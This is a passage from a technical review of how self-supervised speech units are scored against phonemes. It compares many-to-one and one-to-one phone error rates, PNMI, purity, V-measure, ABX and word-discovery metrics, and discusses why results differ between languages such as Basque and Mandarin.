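| HuBERT, MMS-ulab | Yes | 54.4% | 113.6% | 192.0% |
| HuBERT, VP-20 | Yes | 57.6% | 98.0% | 178.7% |
| SpidR, MMS-ulab | Yes | 64.6% | 65.4% | 133.5% |
| SpidR, VP-20 | Yes | 64.4% | 61.7% | 136.6% |

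The 256 units removed between half and two thirds of the uncertainty about the phoneme, which is a lot for networks that had no labels and at most ten hours of the language. The transcripts were much worse, with a PER above 100% in every one-to-one result. A system that printed nothing would have a PER of 100%, since every phoneme would count as a deletion.

The choice of rule can reverse a conclusion. Finetuning the SpidR model trained on VP-20 reduced its many-to-one PER from 64.5% to 61.7%, which suggests that the ten hours helped, but it raised the one-to-one PER from 120.0% to 136.6%.

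Poli and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the second track to the strict assignment, not to the smaller number of units. They may be right, but the table can't show it because the two tracks use different units. SpidR's units are also produced differently, from its own codes in the many-to-one track and by k-means in the one-to-one track. Scoring the same 40 or so units under both rules would show how much the assignment contributes.

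### Extra phonemes and rare phonemes

For the finetuned SpidR baseline trained on VP-20 and scored with the many-to-one rule, 69% of the errors were insertions, 28% were substitutions and 4% were deletions. At a PER of about 62%, that means roughly 43 extra phonemes, 17 wrong ones and two or three missing ones for every 100 in the true sequence. The transcript therefore contains most of the right phonemes, along with many that shouldn't be there. Some of the matches must be luck, because a sequence with many extra phonemes is more likely to contain the right one by chance.

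Many of these extra phonemes probably come from stray switches between units, like the one at frame 7 of the 15-frame example. A switch within a sound adds no extra phoneme to the transcript under the many-to-one rule if both units stand for the same phoneme, as u1 and u2 do, but it always adds at least one under the one-to-one rule. This is probably a large part of why the PERs go so far above 100%. Poli and colleagues suggest smoothing the units across neighbouring frames.

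A rare phoneme can disappear from the transcript under the many-to-one rule and be matched to an unrelated unit under the one-to-one rule. Suppose two of the 20 /s/ frames in the example were really /z/, so that the language has four phonemes and there are four units. Both /z/ frames are in u4, along with 18 frames of /s/. Under the many-to-one rule, u4 stands for /s/, and /z/ never appears in the transcript. The one-to-one rule requires a unit for /z/, and the best pairing gives it u2, the only unit left. None of the 20 frames in u2 is a /z/, and 18 of them are /a/, so the transcript mislabels all 20 as /z/.

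The same thing happens on a larger scale in real data. Frequent sounds such as /a/, /i/ and silence take up several clusters each, while a rare phoneme may not have a cluster of its own. When every phoneme must be matched to exactly one cluster, the extra clusters for frequent sounds are matched to phonemes they represent badly. Each of those clusters covers many frames, so many frames are assigned the wrong phoneme.

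With more units, a rare phoneme is more likely to be the most common phoneme in at least one of them. *Are discrete units necessary for Spoken Language Modeling?* (2022) reports this for a group of "hard" English phonemes, most of which had their own units with 500 clusters. At that size, more units also represented the same phoneme as another unit. Poli and colleagues propose starting with a large set of units and merging them in stages until the number is right, which might keep the rare phonemes without so many surplus units.

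### Better scores from more units

Under a many-to-one mapping, a researcher can improve the score by using more units. In the extreme case that Poli and colleagues describe, every frame gets its own unit. The 100-frame example would then have 100 units, each with exactly one phoneme, so phone purity and PNMI would both be 1 and the transcript would be perfect. The units would also be useless, since none would occur twice. Cluster purity reflects this problem. It would be only 3/100, or 0.03, because the most common unit for each of the three phonemes would cover one frame. V-measure would fall from 0.69 to 0.37.

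Less extreme divisions move the scores in the same direction. Dividing a unit in two, even at random, can't lower phone purity, because both halves can keep the old unit's phoneme and one may match a different phoneme better. PNMI can't fall either, because knowing which half a frame is in also means knowing which unit it came from. Raising k in k-means can still lower the scores, because it forms new clusters instead of just dividing the old ones.

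Kothari, Gangwar and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Multi-Speaker Unit Vocoders*, show how large the effect can be. They took activations from one layer of a network trained on 30,000 hours of speech in 23 Indian languages. They then clustered activations from 1,200 hours of speech five times, with between 500 and 10,000 units. In all four languages that they scored, phone purity and PNMI rose while cluster purity fell:

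| Language | Phone purity, 500 → 10,000 units | Cluster purity | PNMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.336 → 0.539 | 0.123 → 0.049 | 0.22 → 0.51 |
| Hindi | 0.291 → 0.522 | 0.126 → 0.045 | 0.19 → 0.50 |
| Tamil | 0.303 → 0.474 | 0.140 → 0.055 | 0.17 → 0.42 |
| Telugu | 0.311 → 0.502 | 0.152 → 0.049 | 0.17 → 0.45 |

The Bengali PNMI more than doubled, although the network and its activations did not change. At 10,000 units, the most common unit for a Bengali phoneme covered, on average, about a twentieth of that phoneme's frames.

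The larger sets, which had higher PNMI, did carry more information about the words. Kothari and colleagues trained a network to turn the units back into speech, and had a speech recogniser transcribe the result. With no other information about the speaker or language, the word error rate for Bengali fell from 60% with 500 units to 25% with 10,000, compared with 13% for the original recordings. But any finer description of the sound should make the rebuilt speech clearer, whether or not it is any closer to a list of phonemes.

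A large set of units can also be harder to predict. Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, trained language models to predict the next unit in a recording. The prediction loss of their smallest model, with 135 million parameters, was 2.05 with 500 units and 4.01 with 2,500. Some increase is natural when there are more units to choose from. But the loss of a model with 360 million parameters rose much less, from 2.21 to 2.67, so the increase depends partly on model size.

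DiscoPhon fixes the number of units at 256 to make its comparisons fair, but models differ in how many of the 256 they use. Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026), in *GSLM2*, recommend reporting the perplexity of the units alongside purity and PNMI:

perplexity = 2^H(unit)

Perplexity is the number of equally common units that would give the same uncertainty. In the 100-frame example it is 2^1.980, or about 3.9, because the four units are almost equally common. Higuchi and colleagues compared SpidR with SpidR 2.0, their successor to it. Both models have 256 codes, but on English audiobooks SpidR used 203 of them and SpidR 2.0 used only 128.

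When both models were trained on the same 19 languages, SpidR had a higher PNMI than SpidR 2.0 on DiscoPhon's test languages (58.1% against 51.6%) but a worse many-to-one PER (88.6% against 65.4%). SpidR 2.0's fewer, longer units lowered its PNMI and probably improved its PER by reducing insertions. The choice of layer may also partly explain the difference in PER. Higuchi and colleagues used the layer with the best PNMI, which was the fifth for SpidR. Poli and colleagues chose by ABX and used the sixth layer of their VP-20 model, which had a PER of 64.5% without finetuning.

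### What are the extra units?

Some units represent only part of a sound. To say /p/, a speaker closes the lips, holds back the air for a moment and then releases it. *Phonetic Analysis of Self-supervised Representations of English Speech* (Wells, Tang and Richmond, 2022) found that HuBERT tends to represent the closure and release of such consonants by a sequence of different units. A many-to-one mapping can label both parts /p/, but a one-to-one mapping has to mislabel one of them. A many-to-one mapping may still mislabel some closures, because those of /p/, /t/ and /k/ are all close to silence. A single unit could reasonably cover all three, but the mapping would give it only one label.

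Duration is a rough test of whether a unit could be a whole phoneme. *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories*, a paper on how infants learn speech sounds, notes that researchers use "phonetic category" only for something about as long as a vowel or consonant. Higuchi and colleagues measured an average phone duration of 82 milliseconds in their English recordings, excluding silence. SpidR's units averaged about half that, at 40 milliseconds, while SpidR 2.0's lasted about 70 to 90. A unit of the right length could still be a variant of a phoneme or a mixture of several.

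Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech*, looked at the mapping from the phoneme's side. They took 40 categories of American English sounds and calculated how often each unit occurred within each category:

p(unit | phoneme) = frames with that phoneme and unit / all frames with that phoneme

If a phoneme always produced the same unit, the entropy of this distribution would be zero. In the English wav2vec 2.0 model, the average was 3.97 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about 16 units. In XLSR, a related model trained on many languages, it was 3.52 bits, or about 11 units. These figures somewhat overstate how much the units vary, because both models describe each stretch of speech with one code from each of two lists, so even a perfectly consistent phoneme would involve two units.

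The spread varied with how people produce the sounds. In wav2vec 2.0, vowels averaged 4.28 bits and consonants 3.78, which makes sense because vowels vary more with stress, accent and neighbouring sounds. /v/ had 4.40 bits and /f/ had 3.41, although speakers make both with the lower lip against the upper teeth. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that the vocal cord vibration in /v/ varies more between speakers.

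They also measured how much the distributions of two phonemes differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(p, q) = H(m) − ½[H(p) + H(q)], where m is the average of p and q

The divergence is 0 if two phonemes use the same units in the same proportions and 1 if they have no units in common. In the 100-frame example, /a/ and /s/ share no units, so their divergence is 1. For /a/ and /i/, which share u2 and u3, it is 0.75. In both real models, the closest phoneme to /g/ was /k/, which differs from it only in voicing, and the closest to the "sh" of "ship" was the "ch" of "chip". The divergences also correlated with a standard count of differences in articulation, at 0.63 in wav2vec 2.0 and 0.61 in XLSR. So the units partly reflected how phonemes are articulated, even though no phoneme had a unit to itself.

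### Allophones or a failure to abstract?

When several units match one phoneme, the extra units may be legitimate allophones or parts of sounds. A many-to-one mapping is then a fair way to score them, much as linguists group many phones into fewer phonemes. Alternatively, the system may have failed to abstract, dividing a phoneme by speaker, recording conditions or other details that make no difference to the word.

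Several studies support the first interpretation. *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) reports that allophones form smaller clusters within their phoneme's region of activation space. Labrak and colleagues compared 125 units with 250 and found that, with 250, each phoneme got a more specific set of units and didn't scatter across unrelated ones. *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) found that each phoneme corresponded to about six codes in Mimi, a speech compression system, compared with 82 under random assignment. The paper interprets this as a sign that the codes reflect how each sound is pronounced in its context.

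The evidence for the second interpretation comes mostly from large sets of units. Sicherman and Adi (2023), in *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling*, scored HuBERT's units against phonemes with V-measure, which they report from 0 to 100. The score rose from 42.5 with 50 units to 46.6 with 200, then fell to 43.3 with 2,000. The score against speaker identity rose throughout, from 0.7 to 5.2. The speaker scores are small, and V-measure can rise slightly with the number of units even without a real relationship. Still, going beyond 200 units seems to have added more information about the speaker than about the phoneme.

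In the Indian-language study, the most common unit for some phonemes differed between languages when there were more units. With 500 units, /i/ had the same most common unit in Bengali, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. With 10,000, Tamil and Telugu still shared one, but Bengali and Hindi each had their own. Kothari and colleagues take this as a sign that larger sets of units separate the languages. But this is weak evidence when the most common unit covers only a twentieth of a phoneme's frames, because two languages could share most of their units for /i/ and still differ in which is the most frequent.

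Sicherman and Adi also tested whether some units were redundant. They turned speech into units, rebuilt the speech from the units, and converted it into units again. Pairs of units that often replaced each other in the second conversion were probably interchangeable. They then merged an initial 2,000 clusters, giving priority to such pairs. With 200 HuBERT units left, the across-speaker ABX error was 6.1%, compared with 7.5% for ordinary k-means with 200 units. For CPC, another speech network, the same method cut the error slightly at 200 units but raised it from 7.8% to 10.6% at 50.

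The HuBERT result shows that merging units can help, but not whether the merged units are allophones or meaningless duplicates. A system scores better on ABX when it treats two examples of a phoneme alike, so merging either kind would improve the score. A better test would hold the speaker constant and check whether the neighbouring sounds predict which of a phoneme's units appears, then hold the neighbouring sounds constant and change the speaker. Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these sources of variation.

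For sets of a few hundred units, the first interpretation seems closer to the truth, and parts of sounds are probably as important as allophones. With thousands of units, more of the divisions are likely to be irrelevant to the phoneme. Even a perfect set of allophones would still have to be grouped into phonemes, and similarity of sound is not enough to group them correctly. Aspirated and unaspirated p, for example, belong to the same phoneme in English but to different phonemes in Thai. K-means has no information about which differences distinguish words, so it cannot determine which clusters to merge.

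## Do the metrics agree with one another?

Researchers who merge clusters need a score to judge whether the new units are better than the old ones, but different scores often lead to different conclusions. Sometimes this is because the scores measure different things, and sometimes it is because a formula gives too much weight to something irrelevant, such as cluster size or recording length.

### Four tests for a score

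Malan, Slabbert and Kamper (2026), in *Revisiting Lexicon Evaluation in Unsupervised Word Discovery*, judge clustering scores by four properties from earlier research on clustering. Each property compares two ways of grouping the same items, one of which is clearly better, and a good score should rate that one higher. Here are invented examples with frames and units:

- Homogeneity: a unit contains three frames of /a/ and three of /i/. It is better to split it into one unit for each phoneme.
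- Completeness: ten frames of /a/ occupy units of five, three and two frames, and ten frames of /i/ share another unit. It is better to merge the two smaller /a/ units.
- Rag bag: one unit contains four frames of /a/, and another contains one frame each of /s/, /m/, /k/ and /l/. A stray frame of /z/ has to go into one of them. It is better to put it in the mixed unit and keep the other one clean.
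- Size against quality: one phoneme has five frames, and four other phonemes have two each. It is better to separate one frame from the large phoneme than to split all four small phonemes in half.

These are the scores for the worse and then the better grouping in each example:

| Example | Phone purity | Cluster purity | PNMI | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | 0.50 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
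| Completeness | 1 → 1 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 1 → 1 | 0.73 → 0.80 |
| Rag bag | 0.56 → 0.56 | 1 → 1 | 0.43 → 0.43 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Size against quality | 1 → 1 | 0.69 → 0.92 | 1 → 1 | 0.88 → 0.94 |

PNMI improves only in the homogeneity example. The two purities together also detect the difference in the last example, but neither detects the merger of the smaller /a/ units, because cluster purity considers only the largest unit for each phoneme. V-measure fails only the rag bag test, because adding a frame of a new phoneme to a unit of four frames raises the total uncertainty by 5 log₂ 5 − 4 log₂ 4, or 3.61 bits, whether the unit was clean or mixed.

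The BCubed metric scores all four examples correctly. For each frame, precision is the share of frames in its unit that have the same phoneme, and recall is the share of its phoneme's frames that are in that unit. BCubed averages both measures over all frames. In the rag bag example, precision rises from 0.49 to 0.56.

These tests don't reveal another weakness of V-measure. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, object that its denominator includes the entropy of the clustering under evaluation, so the clustering affects the scale as well as the result. When they compared algorithms for finding communities in networks, the choice of measure changed which one seemed best. They recommend dividing by the entropy of the true labels alone, as PNMI does, but they also subtract the information contained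 in the table of counts. If every frame has its own unit, the table contains all the information about the labels, so the corrected score is 0, whereas PNMI would be 1.

The correction matters little when there is plenty of speech. By a standard approximation, units assigned to frames at random would still seem to remove this much uncertainty about the phoneme:

(units − 1) × (phonemes − 1) / (2 × frames × ln 2) bits

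Two hours of speech contain 360,000 frames. With 256 units and 40 phonemes, the formula gives 0.02 bits, out of a possible 5.3. With 10,000 units it gives about 0.8 bits, so even units unrelated to phonemes would have a PNMI of roughly 0.15. Comparisons between small and very large sets of units therefore need a lot of test data.

### Scores for word-like units

Malan and colleagues needed a score for systems that discover words. These systems cut speech into word-like segments and cluster them into a lexicon, ideally with one word per cluster. Purity and V-measure require one correct label for each segment, but a segment may contain half a word or parts of two. For example, if the system cuts "cats eat" after the first /t/, the segments sound like "cat" and "seat".

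Researchers usually get around this with normalized edit distance (NED). They use forced alignment to transcribe each segment as phonemes, then compare every pair of segments in the same cluster. The distance is the number of edits needed to turn one transcription into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. "Cat" and "cats" differ by one edit, and the longer word has four phonemes, so their distance is 0.25. NED is the average over all pairs, so lower is better. Malan and colleagues use its complement, normalized edit similarity (NES), which is 1 − NED.

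The trouble is that the number of pairs grows much faster than the cluster. A cluster of 10 segments contributes 45 pairs and a cluster of 4 only 6, so the larger one has 2.5 times as many segments but 7.5 times as much influence. The weighted version (WNES) first averages the distances within each cluster and then weights each average by the number of segments:

WNES = 1 − Σₖ nₖdₖ / Σₖ nₖ

Here nₖ is the number of segments in cluster k, and dₖ is the average distance between pairs of those segments. The cluster of 10 now counts 2.5 times as much as the cluster of 4.

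NED also doesn't measure whether a word is scattered over many clusters. Researchers often report it with the bitrate, the number of bits per second needed to record which clusters occur. A compact lexicon has a low bitrate, but the calculation doesn't use the true words. Malan and colleagues propose an inverse score, iWNES, which compares the clusters assigned to each true word's occurrences. In one of their illustrations, "the" occurs three times, once as cluster 0, once as cluster 2 followed by cluster 9, and once as cluster 2 alone. The distances between these sequences are 1, 1 and 0.5, so the average similarity is 0.17. The harmonic mean of WNES and iWNES gives a single score.

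They also offer a faster pair, phoneme accuracy (PAcc) and its inverse, iPAcc. PAcc compares each segment only with the most common transcription in its cluster, and iPAcc does the same for the cluster sequences of each word. These took about a 28th of the time to compute, but they bring back the problem of matching, since they can miss differences among the less common items. Malan and colleagues assess the scores as follows:

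| Scores | Homogeneity | Completeness | Rag bag | Size against quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and cluster purity | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| V-measure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| NES | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bitrate | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| WNES and iWNES | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| PAcc and iPAcc | Yes | No | No | Yes |

WNES is marked "no" on the rag bag test, but it can fail only when the stray item partly matches other items. If the stray item has nothing in common with any of the others, as in the frame example, WNES scores the better grouping higher, at 0.44 against 0.33. But it gives a higher score for putting a stray "cats" in a cluster of four "cat" segments than in a mixed cluster of four unrelated words, because "cats" does so little harm in the "cat" cluster. This seems sensible for a lexicon, so the failure is probably not serious.

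To test the scores, Malan and colleagues built two artificial lexicons from correctly segmented English words, with about 8,372 clusters each. In one, the five largest clusters were pure and the smaller ones were more mixed, while in the other it was the reverse. They considered the two roughly equal in quality, but the first scored 77% on NES and the second only 26%. On WNES, they scored 46% and 62%. The lexicons differed by 49 percentage points on an unweighted inverse score and by 13 on iWNES, and their combined weighted scores were about the same. Whether the lexicons are equally good is a matter of judgement, but five clusters out of more than 8,000 should not make a difference of 51 points, even if they contain the most common words.

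They also scored three real clustering methods on LibriSpeech, with between 500 and 20,000 clusters. More clusters raised the forward scores (NES, WNES and PAcc) and lowered the inverse ones, much as more units raise phone purity and lower cluster purity. A 3,000-cluster lexicon from a graph-based method had the best combined scores. It was about as good on NES and bitrate as a 1,000-cluster lexicon from another method, but its cluster sizes were much closer to real word frequencies.

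This is some evidence for the new scores, although a lexicon could have clusters of the right sizes with the wrong words in them. Malan and colleagues have not tested whether the scores predict how useful a lexicon is for later tasks. They point out that much research on word discovery relies on NED, which makes it hard to tell how far the field has progressed.

### Short stretches and whole utterances

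In *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language*, Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues (2021) applied four scores to the same units and found that the best number of units depended on the score. The length of the recordings can matter as much as the size of the clusters.

Higy and colleagues used two networks. One learned to compress about 15 hours of speech into units and rebuild the audio from them. The other learned to match photographs with spoken captions, using about 34 hours of captions. Each network had a layer that replaced every activation vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook, and that entry's number served as the unit. The researchers tried codebooks of 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 entries. In the caption network, they also tried placing the codebook after the first, second or third of the four recurrent layers. They trained each version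 three times and scored untrained copies for comparison.

Both networks are small and weak by current standards, and the best normalized mutual information (NMI) was only slightly above 0.25. The experiment's findings about the scores are more useful today than its findings about which codebook did best.

NMI, as they define it, is the same as V-measure. Their diagnostic classifier was a probe that predicted the phoneme from the unit, and they calculated ABX from edit distances between unit sequences. The fourth score, representational similarity analysis (RSA), works on pairs of utterances. For each pair, the researcher measures the edit distance between the two phoneme transcriptions and that between the two unit sequences. The score is the correlation between these two distances over many pairs, so it is high if utterances with similar phonemes also have similar units. RSA doesn't require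 an alignment between frames and phonemes.

In the caption network, NMI and the classifier gave very similar results, as expected, because a classifier given only a unit's number can learn little more than how often each phoneme occurs with that unit. Scores on both were higher for large codebooks, and were higher at the first two positions than at the third. RSA scores were about as high at the third position as at the second, and at the first position they were highest for medium-sized codebooks. ABX scores tended to be higher for small codebooks, and they showed a smaller advantage for trained networks over untrained ones.

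Higy and colleagues attribute the RSA results to extra information in the units. Units from the first position carried more information about the speaker, especially with large codebooks. A classifier can ignore that information, but it weakens the RSA correlation because two people saying the same sentence will produce different sequences of units.

To explain the ABX results, they recalculated RSA on the same three-phoneme stretches that ABX uses. Across the versions of the caption network, the correlation between ABX and RSA was 0.93 when RSA used these stretches, but 0.16 when it used whole captions. The problem lay in comparing such short sequences, rather than in giving short clips to a network that had learned from whole captions. When they ran the network on whole captions and cut out the units for each stretch afterwards, the correlation with whole-caption RSA was still only 0.14.

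Suppose a codebook has 1,024 entries, and two recordings of /beg/ are encoded as units 17-402-88 and 951-63-530. They share no units, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. A recording of /bag/ encoded as 204-77-815 is also at distance 1 from both, so the ABX trial is a tie. With 32 entries, the two recordings of /beg/ are more likely to share a unit, which would break the tie. Whole captions contain dozens of phonemes, so even with a large codebook some pairs share more units than others.

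The measured distances fit this account. Higy and colleagues calculated the skew of the distances in the caption network, which is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and strongly negative when most values are near the maximum:

| Codebook size | Whole captions | Three-phoneme stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.04 | −1.66 |
| 1,024 | −1.40 | −7.92 |

But ties can't be the whole explanation, because ABX and RSA agreed in the network that rebuilds audio, where distances between short stretches were also skewed (−2.79 with 1,024 codebook entries). They agreed whether RSA used short stretches or whole captions. Both ABX and RSA favoured small codebooks, while NMI and classifier scores changed little with codebook size. Higy and colleagues suggest that the two networks differ because this one encodes each moment from a short context, whereas the caption network uses the whole utterance.

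They recommend using NMI or a classifier for short stretches when codebook sizes differ, and checking any result with more than one score. But codebook size biases both measures. A classifier's accuracy behaves much like phone purity, and Jerdee and colleagues found that NMI favours too many groups.

### Conflicts among current models

Fixing the number of units doesn't make the scores agree. All the systems in DiscoPhon's many-to-one track have 256 units, and Poli and colleagues report these averages over the test languages for their two finetuned SpidR models:

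| Score | Pretrained on MMS-ulab | Pretrained on VP-20 |
|---|---|---|
| PNMI (higher is better) | 64.6% | 64.4% |
| Boundary F1 (higher is better) | 68.9% | 64.4% |
| R-value (higher is better) | 51.6% | 53.3% |
| PER (lower is better) | 65.4% | 61.7% |
| ABX error on vectors (lower is better) | 6.4% | 5.1% |

The PNMI scores are effectively tied, since the difference is smaller than the variation between repeated k-means runs in the HuBERT study. The MMS-ulab model has the better F1, but the VP-20 model does better on the other three scores. The pattern was the same on the six development languages.

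F1 and the R-value disagree even though both measure boundaries. Both depend only on the hit rate and the amount of over-segmentation, so we can estimate these from the two scores. The MMS-ulab model seems to find about 86% of the true boundaries and to predict about 50% too many. The VP-20 model finds about 78% and predicts a little over 40% too many. These figures are rough because the published scores are averages over six languages. They suggest that finding more true boundaries raises the MMS-ulab model's F1, while the extra boundaries lower its R-value more than its F1. Extra boundaries also add phonemes to the transcript, which probably contributes to the model's higher PER.

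PNMI and ABX can conflict too. Poli, Luthra and colleagues (2025), in *SpidR*, compared sets of 256 units from models trained on English audiobooks. They also trained a language model on each set and tested how often it preferred real words to non-words. WavLM in this table is a model similar to HuBERT with extra training to make it robust to changes in the recording:

| Units | ABX error on units | PNMI | Real word preferred |
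|---|---|---|---|
| SpidR's own codes | 6.31% | 0.602 | 69.8% |
| SpidR with k-means | 7.20% | 0.636 | 71.9% |
| WavLM with k-means | 7.01% | 0.667 | 69.7% |
| HuBERT with k-means | 7.32% | 0.637 | 65.5% |

A different model does best on each metric. The k-means units from SpidR and HuBERT score almost the same on ABX and PNMI, but the scores of language models trained on those units differ by more than six percentage points.

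The SpidR paper nevertheless calls ABX and PNMI reliable proxies for language-modelling performance. Its evidence is that, within each model, layers with better scores tended to produce better language models. Poli and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't capture differences between models well, and that SpidR's last layers influence them because those layers do badly on almost everything. So the scores seem useful for choosing a layer, but much less so for choosing between two good models. *Kanade* (2026), which presents a system for turning speech into units, similarly concludes that ABX and PNMI may not be enough to judge how well units will work in later tasks. It also cites a case in which PNMI peaked early in training and then fell, while the word error rate kept improving.

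A model that does better than another on ABX can even do worse once both are trained on labelled data. SpidR, a modified version of DinoSR, had an across-speaker ABX error of 3.66% on clean recordings, compared with 4.72% for DinoSR. But after both were adapted to speech recognition with ten hours of transcribed speech, SpidR's word error rate was 11.0% and DinoSR's was 7.2%. Poli and colleagues suggest that a model may keep different kinds of information in different parts of its activation vectors. Training with labels can pick out the part that holds the phonemes, whereas ABX compares whole vectors, so other information in them can blur the differences between phonemes.

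### Choosing a score

The choice depends on what the researcher wants to know:

| Question | Suitable score | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Does the unit reveal the phoneme? | PNMI | Rises when units are divided |
| Does each phoneme keep to one unit? | Completeness, or cluster purity | Perfect if everything is in one unit |
| Does a clustering balance the two? | V-measure | Hides which of the two has changed |
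| Do the units contain much besides phonemes? | RSA on whole utterances | Doesn't identify the extra information |
| Are two sounds distinct before clustering? | ABX on vectors | Doesn't show whether the units will keep them apart |
| Do the units give a correct transcript? | PER | Depends on the rule for naming units |
| Are the boundaries in the right places? | R-value, with precision and recall | Ignores which phonemes they separate |
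| Do word-like clusters match real words? | WNES and iWNES | Not yet tested against later tasks |

A linguist trying to discover an inventory needs good answers to the first two questions at once, with about the right number of units.

None of these scores can distinguish allophones from arbitrary divisions of a phoneme. Kothari and colleagues interpret low cluster purity in large sets of units as a sign of finer detail within phonemes, but dividing every phoneme by speaker would also lower purity.

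## Why does the match differ between languages?

Units match phonemes much better in some languages than in others. Poli and colleagues pretrained a SpidR model on VP-20 and finetuned it on ten hours of speech from each DiscoPhon language. With 256 units and the many-to-one rule, its phone error rate (PER) was 41% in Basque and 96% in Mandarin. The average for the six test languages was 62%, so the other four (English, French, Japanese and Wolof) averaged about 58%.

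Mandarin phonemes may be harder to discover, but the gap could also come from the recordings, the languages in the training data, or how people made the phoneme lists and labels.

### The gap between Basque and Mandarin

DiscoPhon takes its German, English, French and Wolof recordings and alignments from the 2017 Zero Resource Speech Challenge. Its recordings for the other eight languages, including Basque and Mandarin, come from Common Voice, a collection in which volunteers read single sentences aloud. The labels for these eight come from VoxCommunis, a project that aligned Common Voice with the Montreal Forced Aligner. Basque and Mandarin therefore share a speaking style and an aligner, so differences in these can't explain the gap between them. However, the aligner needs a separate dictionary and acoustic model for each language, and these may be better for Basque than for Mandarin.

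In other comparisons, speaking style can matter a great deal. *MAUBERT* (Ortiz Tandazo, Khentout and colleagues, 2026) tested several networks on read and casual speech in English and French. HuBERT's ABX error within speakers was 4.7% on read speech and 9.4% on casual speech, and its error across speakers also doubled.

Phoneme inventory size probably explains only a small part of the gap between Mandarin and Basque. Mandarin has 42 phonemes in DiscoPhon and Basque has 29, but the other four test languages average 38.5, nearly as many as Mandarin, and their average PER is far lower than Mandarin's. The six development languages have fewer phonemes on average than the test languages (33.5 against 37.5), yet their average PER is slightly higher, at 63%.

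The particular sounds may matter more than their number. The Mandarin list has eleven simple vowels, and the Basque list has five. When a unit changes in the middle of a Basque vowel, the old and new units probably stand for the same phoneme, because the five vowels are far apart. In Mandarin they are more likely to stand for two neighbouring vowels, which causes an insertion. Mandarin also has six pairs of consonants that differ only in aspiration, such as /p/ and /pʰ/. Basque has some difficult contrasts too, including one among three fricatives similar to s or "sh". Poli and colleagues report that many substitutions replace another sound, even a plosive or a fricative, with a simple vowel, but they give only an average over languages.

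Tone cannot lower the Mandarin score directly, because the labels don't include it. It could lower the score indirectly if the model used some of its 256 units to separate tones, leaving fewer for vowels and consonants. Osakuade and King found that 500 k-means units keep Mandarin vowels distinct but lose much of the tone, which suggests that this isn't the main problem. But their task was easier than DiscoPhon's, because their probes were trained on labels and the vowels' boundaries were known.

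Osakuade and King's results for Yorùbá, a tone language of West Africa, show that the best way to form units can also depend on the language. Yorùbá tones are mostly level, while Mandarin tones rise and fall. Averaging the activations over each vowel before clustering, which removes changes in pitch, lowered the tone score from 0.70 to 0.57 in Mandarin but only from 0.77 to 0.76 in Yorùbá. Replacing k-means with a small neural network raised the tone score to 0.78 in Mandarin and lowered it to 0.66 in Yorùbá. The speech models and recordings also differed between the two languages, so tone type may not be the only reason for these differences.

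### The effect of the training languages

VP-20 comes from recordings of the European Parliament, with about 300 hours in each of 20 languages. Basque is unrelated to any of these languages, but its five vowels are much like those of Spanish, which is one of the 20. Mandarin is also unrelated to all 20, and ten hours of finetuning may not have been enough to make up for this.

A comparison by Osakuade and King, in *Phonetic analysis of HuBERT Self-supervised representation for Yoruba*, is consistent with this explanation. They took a HuBERT trained only on English and scored its units on English and Yorùbá:

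| Units | PNMI, English | PNMI, Yorùbá | Cluster purity, English | Cluster purity, Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Increasing the number of units from 50 to 200 improved PNMI more in English than in Yorùbá. But besides the training language, Yorùbá has tones, unlike English, and the recordings come from separate collections.

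Researchers can isolate the effect of training by training one model on each of two languages and testing both models on both languages. If one language is simply harder, both models will do worse on it. If training matters, each model will do better on the language it was trained on.

*Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories* describes such an experiment with American English and Japanese. The researchers trained separate models on read and spontaneous speech in each language, with 9 to 20 hours of recordings per model. The model trained on the matching language had a lower ABX error for 81.7% of the 1,295 pairs of sounds tested. This is good evidence that the training language matters, although the models were much simpler than SpidR and the size of the effect may differ in DiscoPhon.

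Languages can score differently even when all are in the training data. Kothari and colleagues used the same network, units, collection of recordings and aligner for four Indian languages without tones. Even with 10,000 units, PNMI was lower in Tamil and Telugu than in Bengali and Hindi. The Tamil recordings may be harder, since a speech recogniser had a word error rate of 31% on the original recordings, compared with 13% or 14% in the other languages. This doesn't explain the lower score for Telugu. Telugu and Tamil are in the same language family, so they may share sounds that the units represent poorly.

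An untrained baseline would help separate these causes. Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues found that speech models generally had higher ABX errors on five Common Voice languages than on the five languages of the 2017 challenge, which they attribute to phonetic complexity. But MFCCs, which are untrained, also had higher errors, with a within-speaker error of 20.0% on the Common Voice languages and 14.7% on the 2017 languages. Some of the difference must therefore come from the sounds, the recordings or the labels. If DiscoPhon reported the same baseline for each language, it would show how much the results for Basque and Mandarin differ before any learning. Without it, the training languages and the difficulty of Mandarin's contrasts both remain plausible explanations.

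### What carries over to a new language?

Sounds that are new to a model may still be made with familiar movements of the lips, tongue and vocal cords. Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues use their model, MauBERT, to test whether these movements carry over better than whole phones. They built it by training the English HuBERT further on 788 hours of speech in 55 languages, this time with phone labels.

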